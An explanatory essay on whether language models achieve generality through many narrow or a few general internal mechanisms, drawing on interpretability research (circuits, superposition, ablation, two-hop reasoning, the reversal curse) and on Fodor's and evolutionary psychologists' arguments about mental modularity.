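# Does language model generality come from many narrow mechanisms or a few general ones?

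## What the question asks and how mechanisms in a language model are found

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The training objective is the same whatever the text is about, yet the model can translate, add, write programs and answer questions about history. It might do this with many narrow mechanisms, a few general ones, or a mixture. Here, a mechanism is a set of parts inside the model that together carry out one identifiable computation. A narrow mechanism contributes only for a restricted class of inputs or tasks, while a general mechanism performs the same computation across many unrelated tasks.

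Researchers have opposite expectations about the answer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) traces its field, the study of the computations inside trained networks, to the hypothesis that a network generalises because it handles new cases with the same computations as old ones. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses the work of Beckmann and Queloz, who hold that language models instead rely on "parallel, heterogeneous mechanisms", with different internal processes for different tasks. Psychology has an older version of the dispute, in which Jerry Fodor listed features that distinguish a mental module from the rest of the mind.

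### Three quantities in one question

"Many narrow or a few general" combines three things that can vary separately: the number of mechanisms, the range of content each can handle, and the number of tasks that depend on each. For example, a mechanism that tells which of two numbers is larger would be narrow in content because it handles only numbers, but sorting dates, comparing prices and reading a league table could all depend on it. A mechanism that reverses any list of words would work on any subject matter, but hardly any task would need it.

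The answer could therefore plausibly be mixed. For example, a model might store each country's capital in its own small group of neurons and use a few general operations to retrieve the one needed to answer a prompt. Researchers could then correctly describe the mechanisms they studied as narrow or general, depending on whether they looked at storage or retrieval.

Two hypothetical models illustrate the difference. Both add numbers in three formats: digits (12 + 7), words (twelve plus seven) and Python code. The one-adder model has a converter for each format, which turns the input into a common internal form and passes it to a single adder. The three-adder model has a separate, unconnected adder for each format. The one-adder model has the general solution, even though it has four mechanisms and the other model has three. We therefore learn little about generality from counting mechanisms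 unless we also know which tasks depend on which mechanisms.

### Why equal test scores leave the matter open

Suppose both invented models give the right answer to every sum in every format. Then no test of their answers can tell them apart. Real models make mistakes, which carry some information (a fault in a single adder should show up in all three formats), but the difficulty remains. Millière and Buckner (2024) argue in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* that all behavioural testing has this limit, because the mapping from input to output is insufficient evidence about the mechanism in between.

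For some networks, input–output trials at a given delay provably cannot reveal the internal mechanism. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) compares a recurrent network of four noisy units, whose signals loop back, with a chain whose signals run one way only. At a chosen delay, the two have identical input–output laws, so no number of input–output trials at that delay can distinguish them. Yet a measure of how far each network works as an integrated whole is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain. Recordings from one interior unit also differ between the two networks.

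Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared a more concrete pair. They took a small network that an open-ended evolutionary search had produced, which outputs a picture of a skull, and trained a second network by ordinary gradient descent to output the same picture. Since the input is only a pixel's position, they could draw what every hidden neuron does across the whole picture. The evolved network came close to using one intact function for each aspect of the image. The trained network had what they call a fractured representation, in which information about a single concept is split into disconnected, redundant pieces. They use adding numbers as an example of such a concept, so the three-adder model is a simple case of a fractured representation. The skull networks show that real networks can produce the same output with very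 different internals. The paper hypothesizes that large language models also have fractured representations, but the skull networks are far too small to settle this.

### The parts of a transformer

The dominant design for language models is the transformer. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description that most later work uses. At each token position runs a residual stream, which is the sum of the original token vector and everything that the layers so far have added to it. The stream does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from it and adds its result back:

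$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once that layer's attention output has gone in.

The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel and independently. A head moves information: it reads from the stream at one token's position and writes to the stream at another's. The MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position by itself, and its hidden units are the neurons. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, use a common reading of the MLP block as a memory of keys and values:

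$$y = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Neuron $i$ compares the incoming vector $x$ with its key $k_i$. The better the match, the more of its value vector $v_i$ it adds to the stream ($\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that heads mostly route and combine information across positions, while MLP blocks often transform it and retrieve facts. To compute 12 + 7, heads would bring both numbers to the last position, and neurons there would write 19 to the stream.

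Here, a component is an attention head or a whole MLP block. Any component can use the output of any earlier one, so the design leaves open whether a model has many narrow mechanisms or a few general ones; for example, it allows three adders but does not require them.

### Why one neuron can serve several features

Most neurons in a language model do not have a single function. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that stands for one concept or property, and a model appears to have many more features than neurons. Neurons also have to share the dimensions of the residual stream. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that, halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 neurons per dimension that can write to the stream.

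Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates it with three colours in two dimensions. Red, blue and green can point 120 degrees apart, each with length 1. The dot product with the red direction then measures how much red is present. It is 1 if only red is active and −½ if only blue is active. The −½ should be 0, and a function that sets negative numbers to zero corrects it. If red and blue are both active, the dot product is ½ instead of 1, and the function does not correct that error. The scheme therefore works well as long as two colours seldom occur together.

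Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training produces such arrangements. They trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored extra features at oblique angles, despite the interference this caused. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews theoretical models in which a single linear map can recover every combination of active features only if the width grows nearly quadratically with the number active at once.

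A neuron that takes part in several unrelated features is polysemantic. Attention heads can be polysemantic too, and Sharkey and colleagues conclude that networks do not divide naturally into architectural components such as neurons and heads. Polysemanticity can lead researchers to miscount mechanisms. If two tasks use the same neuron for different features, a researcher who sees the shared neuron may wrongly infer that the tasks share a computation.

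### How researchers find a circuit

A circuit is the subset of a model's parts that is causally responsible for a behaviour. To find one, researchers start with pairs of prompts. Millière and Buckner use "The capital of France is" and the same prompt with Germany in place of France. In a method called activation patching, the researcher runs the model on the France prompt and saves the activity of every part. The researcher then runs the model on the Germany prompt, but replaces one part's activity with its saved activity from the France run. If the answer shifts from Berlin towards Paris, that part carries information the answer depends on. The researcher can also do the reverse, putting activity from the Germany run into the France run.

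Patching needs a separate run for every part. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, worked with models of 234 to 1,188 components, which is feasible, but the same models have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. Researchers therefore estimate the effect of patching with a gradient:

$$\hat e_c = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)^{\top} \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial a_c}$$

The bracket is how much the activity $a_c$ of part $c$ changes when the altered prompt $x'$ replaces the clean prompt $x$. The other factor is how steeply the score $L$ (here the log-probability of the correct answer) changes with that activity. Their product approximates the effect of patching each part, and it can be computed for all parts at once. The estimate fails where the slope is nearly zero at the clean prompt, so a refined version averages the slope over several points on the path between the two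 prompts (five in Li and Subramani's case).

They then keep the top-scoring parts for each prompt, such as the top 10%, and define the task's circuit as the parts that recur in at least a given share of the prompts, such as half. They have to choose both thresholds and the scoring method. When they ran two methods on the same tasks, the resulting component circuits had an average overlap of only 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a reason to treat any single circuit diagram as one estimate among several.

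Researchers check the result by ablation, which means switching off the chosen parts and seeing what the model can no longer do. The simplest way is to set each part's activity to zero, but the rest of the model may never receive that value in normal use. The usual alternatives are to replace the part's activity with its average or with its activity on an altered prompt. Removing any part also reduces the model's capacity somewhat, so a fair test compares ablating the circuit with ablating a random set of parts of the same size and kind.

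### What to measure once a circuit is in hand

Necessity is how much removing the circuit hurts performance on its task. Li and Subramani compute it as accuracy with the random set removed, minus accuracy with the circuit removed, divided by the intact model's accuracy. If a model scores 100% intact, 90% without the random set and 15% without the circuit, necessity is 0.75. Sufficiency is how much of the performance remains when everything outside the circuit is switched off.

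Neither property shows that the circuit is specific to the task. A part that every task needs, such as one that helps write out any answer, would pass the necessity test for every task. Li and Subramani therefore add two measures. Consistency is how much the same parts recur across examples of a task. Specificity is how much more ablating a circuit damages its own task than other tasks. They estimate it as the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated, minus the average accuracy it loses when other tasks' circuits are ablated instead.

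Overlap between two circuits $A$ and $B$ is the Jaccard index, the number of parts in both divided by the number in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose the one-adder model has an adder of 60 neurons and a separate 20-neuron converter for each format. The circuit for digits has 80 neurons, and so does the circuit for words. The two circuits share the adder's 60 neurons and contain 100 distinct neurons in total, so their overlap is 60/100, or 0.6. In the three-adder model, each format has its own 80 neurons, so the overlap is 0.

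Two circuits of equal size that share half their neurons score only 0.33 on the index, where one might expect 0.5. The score expected by chance depends on circuit size. For two random picks of 1% of a model's neurons, it is about 0.005. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) extend such comparisons to 46 tasks in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*.

Ablation of the two invented models would give this pattern:

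| Part switched off | Digits | Words | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-adder model: the adder | fails | fails | fails |
| One-adder model: the digit converter | fails | works | works |
| Three-adder model: the digit adder | fails | works | works |

Removing a digit converter and removing a digit-only adder both spoil addition only in digits, so a researcher who found one part with this effect and stopped there could report a format-specific adder in a model that has none. Stronger evidence for a shared adder would be a part whose removal spoils addition in all three formats but not an unrelated task, such as naming capitals. Without testing the unrelated task, the researcher couldn't tell whether the part is needed for every answer.

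Specificity also distinguishes the models. In the one-adder model, removing either the digit circuit or the word circuit lowers accuracy on digits by 100 points, because both circuits contain the adder. The specificity of the digit circuit against the other two formats is therefore zero. In the three-adder model, it is 100 points.

All this depends on granularity, the size of the units used to describe circuits. Suppose that the three separate adders occupy different neurons in the same four MLP blocks, and that each format has its own attention head. If the units are whole blocks and heads, each circuit has five components and any two circuits share four, so their overlap is 4/6, or 0.67. The three-adder model then looks even more unified than the one-adder model did at the level of neurons. Switching off the four blocks would also stop addition in every format.

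### One adder or several in real models

Naganna and colleagues ran an experiment close to the invented one. In three Llama-3 models, they separately located the neurons that matter for arithmetic in symbolic sums, word problems and Python code, then selected the neurons common to all three formats. In the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters, they switched off the other late-layer neurons and found that about 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer were enough to add and subtract nearly as well as the full model. Performance fell rapidly when they removed the shared neurons, but changed little when they removed the same number of random ones. They also took sums that the model got right in one format and wrong in another. Copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction.

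This favours one adder over three, with reservations. The experiments left all attention heads and the earlier layers intact, and any converters would probably be there. The copying result is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the copy may transfer a finished sum instead of repairing the addition. The copied activity comes from layer 16 upwards, and from layer 19 a simple classifier can read the answer off the stream in most cases.

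de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, got a less unified picture from 13 models. They compared sums in digits with sums in number words. Median accuracy fell from 87.4% for digits to 36.4% for English words, 17.9% for Spanish and 6.8% for Italian. The overlap with the digit circuit fell in the same order, from 0.145 for English to 0.078 and 0.069. An overlap of 0.145 between circuits of equal size means that about a quarter of the neurons are common to both. That is far above chance and far below what a single adder with small converters would give.

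The two results conflict less than they seem to. Naganna and colleagues searched for neurons using only sums that the model had answered correctly. de Varda and colleagues also included sums that models got wrong, and found that the digit circuit was more active on the word sums that models got right than on those they got wrong. A plausible reading is that these models have arithmetic machinery that works across several formats, but that unfamiliar formats often don't activate it. de Varda and colleagues caution that shared neurons do not establish a shared algorithm.

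Naganna and colleagues sorted the neurons in Llama-3's shared machinery by the pattern each responds to, such as an operand within a certain range or a result with a certain remainder. They found a large collection of partial rules, each of which covers only some sums. Three formats depend on this collection, which is not much like the tidy adder of the invented model.

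## Fodor's argument that general thought cannot be modular

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor set the terms that most philosophers and psychologists still use to debate special-purpose mechanisms in the human mind. He argued that specialised systems, which he called modules, carry out perception and language but not general thought (forming beliefs, planning, solving problems). His argument is based on how much information a system can use while it works, which we can also examine in a transformer.

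### Nine marks of a module

Fodor declined to give a strict definition. When he called a system modular he meant "to some interesting extent", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains that such a system has most of these nine marks:

| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Domain specificity | It handles a restricted subject matter, such as faces |
| Mandatory operation | It runs whenever its stimulus appears: English speakers cannot hear English as mere noise |
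| Limited central accessibility | The person is not conscious of its intermediate steps |
| Fast processing | It takes about half a second or less |
| Informational encapsulation | It cannot use information stored elsewhere while it processes its input |
| Shallow outputs | Its results are cheap to compute and fairly general ("dog", but not "proton") |
| Fixed neural architecture | It occupies its own circuitry in the brain |
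| Characteristic breakdown | It is dissociable: damage can impair it and leave other systems almost intact |
| Characteristic development | It matures on a set schedule, as when children say single words at about 12 months |

The most important property of a module is encapsulation, which means that the module can use its current input and its own stored information, but not at least some of the information available to the rest of the mind. *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1985) compares a module to "a special-purpose computer with a proprietary database". The standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. The lines still look unequal after the viewer has measured them, so the viewer's belief about their length evidently does not reach the system that produces the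 visual impression.

An encapsulated system can still process information intelligently. Fodor thought that perception involves inference but cannot use everything the person believes, and that earlier psychologists had confused these two issues. Encapsulation helps explain several of the other marks of modularity. A system that uses little information can finish quickly and with little computation, and one with no access to the person's wishes will run whether or not the person wants it to.

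Critics doubt that even perception is encapsulated. When a cough replaces the first sound of a word ending in "-eel", listeners hear "wheel" in a sentence about an axle and "peel" in a sentence about an orange, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The meaning of the sentence seems to affect what they hear. Fodor's claim about general thought does not depend on whether these critics are right.

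### The argument, premise by premise

Fodor called the systems behind general thought central systems. Slightly condensed from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his argument runs:

1. Central systems are responsible for belief fixation, that is, for settling what a person believes.
2. Belief fixation is isotropic and Quinean.
3. An informationally encapsulated system cannot carry out an isotropic and Quinean process.
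4. Modules are informationally encapsulated.
5. So central systems are not modular.

Belief fixation is isotropic if anything a person knows may turn out to be relevant to anything else. For example, nobody could list in advance every fact relevant to whether a bakery is open. The posted hours are relevant, but so might be the date of a religious holiday, a radio report of a power cut, or something the baker said last week about moving house.

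A Quinean process (after the philosopher W. V. Quine) is sensitive to properties of the whole system of beliefs. Suppose the bakery is shut. "The baker overslept" explains this better than "the baker has fled the country" because it is simpler and fits more of what the person already believes. Choosing between them means comparing each with everything the person believes, so looking up one more fact would not settle it.

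Fodor supported the second premise by analogy with science, where a finding in botany can in principle constrain astronomy. The analogy is questionable because science is the work of many people over many years, while one person deciding about a bakery may consider very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the argument needs only the weaker claim that thinking is relatively global. That seems right, but if thinking is global only to a degree, the argument shows only that central systems are non-modular to a degree.

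The third premise is nearly a conceptual truth, because a process that may need any piece of information can't run in a system that is cut off from most of it. The fourth follows from how Fodor defines "module", and it is the premise his opponents have challenged.

### Two gloomy corollaries and two replies

Fodor drew two pessimistic conclusions. The first was that neuroscientists should not expect to find a part of the brain for each kind of reasoning. He thought that distinct brain regions tend to go with restrictions on the flow of information. Where every process can use nearly all the data, as in general thought, he expected "neural equipotentiality", meaning that any region could serve as well as any other.

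Fodor also concluded that general thought should be hard to explain computationally. The more global a process is, he wrote, "the less anybody understands it". Scientists make progress by isolating simple subsystems that behave much the same alone as they do within the larger system. This works for modules but not for a process that depends on everything at once.

Peter Carruthers, a philosopher who argues that the whole mind is modular, uses a weaker definition of "encapsulation" than Fodor does. In Fodor's sense, which is called narrow-scope encapsulation, a system can use no outside information while it works. A system with wide-scope encapsulation can use some outside information, but not all of it. If modules need only wide-scope encapsulation, central systems can be modular and still use a great deal of outside information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Fodor's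 conclusion still holds for modules in his own sense. The weaker condition is also very easy to meet, since it only requires that a system be unable to use some of what is stored in the rest of the mind.

Carruthers argued that a process can be feasible only if some information is inaccessible to it. Richard Samuels replied that feasibility requires only that the process not *read* everything, just as someone with a library card can have access to every book but read only three. This also weakens Fodor's second corollary, because a completely unencapsulated system could still run a short, ordinary computation. The system would need a good way to find the relevant items, though, and Samuels's reply does not provide one.

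### Attention leaves the context open

A transformer has a way to find relevant items, at least among the tokens in its context (the text it has received and written so far). At position $i$, an attention head computes a query vector $q_i$. Every position $j$ up to and including $i$ has a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$, and the head's output is a weighted sum of the values:

$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{\,q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_{m\le i}e^{\,q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d}}$$

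Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The head compares its query with every key and gives more weight to the values of tokens whose keys match better. It does this whatever the tokens are about, so a sentence on botany is as accessible as one on astronomy, and the processing of the context is not encapsulated in Fodor's sense. Samuels's solution is not needed here, because each comparison takes a small, fixed amount of computation and the head can therefore check every token.

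This covers isotropy better than the Quinean part. A weighted sum can register some properties of the whole context, such as how much of it is in French, but nothing in the formula measures simplicity or plausibility. If a model has such a measure, training has built it out of many heads and layers. A model's access to information also doesn't prove that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner warn that attention weights alone are not enough to show how information flows through a network.

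Models can fail badly at using information in their prompt. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models a list of the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 nodes and allowed no written reasoning. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron could name a direct neighbour of a given node 99–100% of the time, but a node exactly two steps away only 9–40% of the time. Each node had three neighbours on average, so by a rough calculation a random guess would be right about 14% of the time, and the weakest result is no better than guessing.

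Other two-step questions are much easier. When Detkov and colleagues put a chain of facts in the prompt, each with a named relation such as "director" or "father", the same three models answered every two-step question correctly and at least 94% of three-step ones. At six steps, Kimi answered 29% correctly and the other two were at chance. The two-step chains may be easier because they have a single path to follow, while the network question requires the model to consider several neighbours and rule out nodes closer than two steps.

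Models also seem to learn this skill late in training. In a test from *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the model has to find someone's birth year by going through an intermediate person. When the prompt had no background text, every model scored at least 99.1% on the one-step version. On the two-step version, only the transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing. So attention gives a model the access that Fodor's isotropy requires, but the model must also learn to combine what it finds, and it does this less accurately as the number of steps grows.

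### Facts in the weights are harder to combine

Most of what a model can recall is stored in its weights, which attention does not search. An MLP block, viewed as a key-value memory, uses only its own weights and the vector arriving at its layer. It closely resembles Fodor's description of a module as a computer with a proprietary database, except that one block can hold facts about many subjects and so is not domain-specific.

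Two-hop questions test this implication. "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" requires one fact linking the film to Steven Spielberg, the bridge entity, and another linking Spielberg to 1946. *Efficiently Learning Branching Networks for Multitask Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) describes a mechanism found in previous work, in which earlier layers identify the bridge entity and later layers use it to look up the answer. The order matters because the layers run once, from first to last. Suppose Spielberg's birth year is in layer 10 and his name does not appear in the stream until layer 15. The model then has both facts but cannot combine them unless training has also stored the birth year in a deeper layer.

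Detkov and colleagues measured how often such combinations fail. They built chains of facts from Wikidata, a public database, using 30 relations between popular entities, and removed chains in which a direct link between non-consecutive entities could serve as a shortcut. They asked each model about every fact separately and kept only the chains for which it answered all of them correctly. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron answered 37–64% of the two-hop questions from memory, compared with 100% when the prompt contained the facts. On questions with four or more hops, they answered at most 12% from memory.

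Storage order is probably not the whole explanation. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews analyses in which the model retrieved the bridge entity correctly but its higher layers often did not use it. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained models on an artificial corpus that included two-hop examples, then asked two-hop questions whose bridge entity had appeared in none of those examples. A general operation for looking up one fact about the result of another should work for any bridge entity. But a standard transformer answered almost none of the questions, and so did a looped transformer, which runs the same layers again and can therefore look up facts stored in early layers a second time.

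Zhang and Chen had more success with a design called Baton, which passes the bridge entity to the second loop as an ordinary input token. Two of its three variants answered almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answer. When the training objective was to predict every token, as it is for language models, accuracy rose and then fell again, although the model could still recall both facts. In these experiments, a model could have both facts without a general way to combine them, and ordinary training did not reliably produce one.

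Models do seem to combine stored facts internally some of the time. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) cites controlled evidence that models sometimes recall and use a bridge entity before they write anything about it, and a score of 64% on filtered two-hop questions would be hard to reach by luck. But a central system in Fodor's sense should be able to combine any two things it has stored, and these models often can't.

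### One fact, two directions

A model can also have trouble retrieving a single fact. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained existing models further on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each of 30 facts appeared in 30 paraphrases, always with the name and description in the same order. For facts with the name first, the largest GPT-3 model got 50.0% right when tested in that order and 0.0% when given the description and asked for the name. In that reversed test, the correct name was no more probable than a random one. For facts with the description first, the model got 96.7% right in the trained order and 0.1% in reverse. Adding other facts in both orders, to teach the model that such sentences are reversible, did not help.

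Berglund and colleagues saw a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training text, and OpenAI may have trained it to say little about private individuals. The most important result for Fodor's argument is that the failure disappears when the fact is in the prompt. A model that reads "A is B" there can infer "B is A".

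So the models can reason about inverse relations but can't retrieve a stored fact in the reverse direction. Swapping the two names in a statement doesn't always preserve its meaning, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes (the reverse of "her mother is" is "her child is"). *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) used controlled experiments to test whether the failure comes from not understanding inverse relations or from left-to-right training. Its models did understand inverse relations, so it attributed the failure to left-to-right training. Training on facts in both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly identical. According to *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024), the problem persists even with trillions of tokens of ordinary text because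 word and name frequencies are so uneven, which presumably leaves many rarer facts in only one order.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found little sign that a successful fix gives a model a single record of a fact that it can use from either end. Training the models to restore hidden words raised reverse accuracy on the invented celebrities to 86.4% for BERT-Large and 45.0% for Gemma-3 4B. But reverse accuracy was zero if the training never hid the first entity in a fact, so the models had to practise predicting that entity.

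Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the activity of MLP neurons when a model answered the two directions of the same fact, and found very different patterns. In Gemma, a simple classifier could not distinguish shifts in activity between a fact and its reverse from shifts between unrelated facts, so the test found no common operation for reversing. The models seem to have learned two separate entries for each fact, although one would be enough. But the classifier could detect only linear relationships, so the entries may still be linked in a more complicated way.

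This partly fits Fodor's description of encapsulation, since the fact is available to one process (answering the forward question) but not to another. But Fodor had in mind a fairly permanent barrier set by the architecture, whereas a change in the training data removes this one. The barriers also don't follow subject matter. Carruthers's wide-scope encapsulation fits better, because a model answering without written reasoning can use much, but not all, of what is in its weights.

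### What written reasoning changes

When a model writes "The director of *Jaws* is Steven Spielberg", it moves the bridge entity from the residual stream into the context. The model then processes the name starting from the first layer, so the second hop becomes a one-fact question, which it can already answer. Written reasoning therefore gets around both the order of the layers and the tendency of higher layers not to use the bridge entity.

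*Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) compared written reasoning with several ways of training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason internally. Its own method, which supervises the intermediate states, came close to written reasoning on two versions of a two-hop task. The other internal methods trailed it by more than 20% on one version and 7% on the other. A model can also combine the two kinds of reasoning. *Physics of Language Models* points out that a model that takes two hops internally for each written step could reason twice as deep in the same number of steps.

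Models can also combine stored knowledge with the context without writing out their reasoning. When Detkov and colleagues put the facts in the prompt under real names, so that the models could also use memory, accuracy at six hops was 36–71%, compared with 4–29% with the prompt alone and 2–6% with memory alone.

Reversal is a harder case for written reasoning. A model asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is gains nothing from writing her name again. It would have to list likely candidates and recall each one's mother until it reached Tom Cruise, which can work if the list is short.

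Fodor described perception as fast and mandatory, and higher thought as slow, global and largely under voluntary control. A single pass through a transformer somewhat resembles perception, and a long stretch of written reasoning somewhat resembles higher thought, even though both use the same layers. This qualifies his third premise, because a process can be fairly global even if each of its steps is not. One pass may be unable to reach much of what the weights contain, but a sequence of passes that share a written record can combine facts that no single pass could.

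### The structural corollary as a prediction

Fodor expected general thought to have no articulated structure. This is easier to check in a language model than in a brain, because researchers can switch off any part of the model. Chemla and Nefdt (2024) observe in *No Such Thing as a General Learner* that one large model could contain two separate networks and a mechanism that recognises the type of input and sends it to the right one, so the fact that one network does everything does not settle the question.

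If Fodor's corollary carries over to language models, ablating the circuit for one reasoning task should damage a model's other reasoning tasks about as much as that task, so specificity should be near zero. Reasoning tasks should also not fall into groups whose circuits overlap heavily with each other but little with those of other groups. Tasks closer to perception, such as recognising a text's language, could still have dedicated components.

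Taken literally, equipotentiality makes the stronger prediction that ablating a task's circuit does no more harm than ablating random parts of the same size. The arithmetic neurons that Naganna and colleagues found in Llama-3 contradict this for addition and subtraction. The weaker prediction is still worth testing by comparing circuits across dozens of tasks.

Finding groups would be more informative than finding none. If the circuits show no grouping, Fodor could be right, but superposition could produce the same result. If reasoning tasks fall into distinct groups, that would count against his inference. He thought specialised parts could form only where the flow of information is restricted (encapsulation), but every attention head in a standard transformer can read the whole preceding context.

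## The case for a mind made of many specialised mechanisms

Fodor confined modules to perception and language. Evolutionary psychologists, who explain the human mind by the problems that ancestral humans had to solve, extended the idea to reasoning and decision-making. Their thesis, massive modularity, is that the mind consists largely or entirely of modules. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby gave the best-known arguments for it, and Carruthers gave the most thorough defence. These writers were discussing minds shaped by natural selection, not transformers trained by gradient descent, so their arguments apply to language models only by analogy and may fail for them.

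### One tool for every job

Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Origins of domain specificity*, argue from the engineering principle that different problems often need different solutions. A device built for one problem can be fast and reliable because its design doesn't have to be compromised to solve another. The body has a heart to pump blood and a liver to break down poisons, and no organ that does both. Vervet monkeys have separate alarm calls for leopards (climb a tree), eagles (look up or dive into the bushes) and snakes (stand up and search the grass). If they had only one call, listeners wouldn't know which response to make. Human ancestors had to find food, choose mates, avoid incest and much else, so Cosmides and Tooby expect the mind to contain many specialised mechanisms.

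The vervet example doesn't show that three different responses need three mechanisms, because one mechanism could produce them all by looking up the predator in a table. Woodward and Cowie's *The Mind is not (just) a System of Modules*, part of a 2004 exchange with Carruthers, also denies that selection usually favours specialised devices. The design it favours depends on how variable the environment is, how much harm each kind of mistake does, and how many resources it takes to build in the ability to tell situations apart. The climate and social life of early humans seem to have been unstable, which would have favoured quick learning. Cosmides and Tooby point out that selection cannot prepare a species for problems it has never met. But if instability was itself a regular feature of the past, selection could have favoured a general ability to cope with it.

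Gradient descent has no foresight either, since it only lowers the error on the training text. Whether sharing a weight forces a compromise depends on the tasks. Suppose two tasks share a weight $w$ and have errors $(w-1)^2$ and $(w+1)^2$. The first task does best at $w = 1$ and the second at $w = -1$. Training on both equally settles at $w = 0$ and leaves an error of 1 on each, while separate weights would bring both errors to zero. If both tasks did best at $w = 1$, sharing would add no error and a second weight would be unnecessary.

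The same reasoning applies to a whole network. Let $g_j$ and $g_k$ be the gradients of the errors on tasks $j$ and $k$. A small training step of size $\eta$ on task $k$ changes the error on task $j$ by about

$$\Delta L_j \approx -\eta\; g_j \cdot g_k$$

If the dot product is positive, training on one task improves performance on the other, and if it is negative, training on one harms the other, which is called interference. The dot product is zero if the tasks depend on no weights in common. The engineering premise therefore holds for a network only where tasks conflict. Where they agree, the same reasoning favours shared mechanisms.

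Even when two tasks conflict, a model doesn't have to develop separate parts for them. Superposition could make the tasks largely independent while they still use many of the same neurons, and a researcher who switched those neurons off would impair both tasks.

### Three reasons why a general learner might fail

Cosmides and Tooby argue that a mind with only general mechanisms would be inefficient and even impossible, because it could not have solved the problems our ancestors had to solve to leave descendants.

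One argument for specialised mechanisms is that learning by trial and error requires a standard for what counts as an error, and that standard differs between domains. Sex with a relative is an error, but so is refusing to help a relative when helping would require little sacrifice. A learner that found it beneficial to avoid sex with relatives, and generalised this to avoiding relatives altogether, would do badly. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that there must be as many specialised mechanisms as there are domains with incommensurable standards of success.

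This premise is false for a language model in its main phase of training, because the same standard applies to every subject. The penalty for each token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, whether the text is about kinship or chess.

A defender could reply that training corresponds to evolution rather than to a lifetime of learning. On Cosmides and Tooby's account, evolution also has a single standard, because designs spread only by contributing to their own propagation. A lifetime would then correspond to one conversation, during which the weights stay fixed and no training signal scores the model's guesses. The model's standards of success would therefore have to come from training. But each standard wouldn't necessarily need its own mechanism, because the model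 could store the standards as knowledge.

The next reason is a poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, meaning that the learner's experience contains too little information to teach what the learner ends up knowing. The example is a rule from the biologist W. D. Hamilton, by which selection favours helping a relative when

$$C < rB$$

Here $C$ is the cost to the helper and $B$ the benefit to the relative, both measured in chances of reproducing, and $r$ is their relatedness, which is ½ for full siblings. If a woman's help would be worth 10 units to her brother, Hamilton's rule says she should help when it costs her less than 5. Selection should have shaped her mother to urge her to help at any cost below 10, and her brother to urge it at any cost below 20. She can't observe which threshold is right for her, and the people around her have an interest in teaching her a wrong one. Natural selection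 can produce the rule because it in effect adds up the results of alternative designs over thousands of generations.

Woodward and Cowie accept that learning needs constraints but deny that the constraints must be innate knowledge contained in modules. Infants, for instance, seem to have a mechanism that draws their eyes to anything roughly face-like, and looking at faces makes them feel good. Together, the mechanism and the good feeling could lead the brain to build a face-recognition system gradually, without any stored theory of faces.

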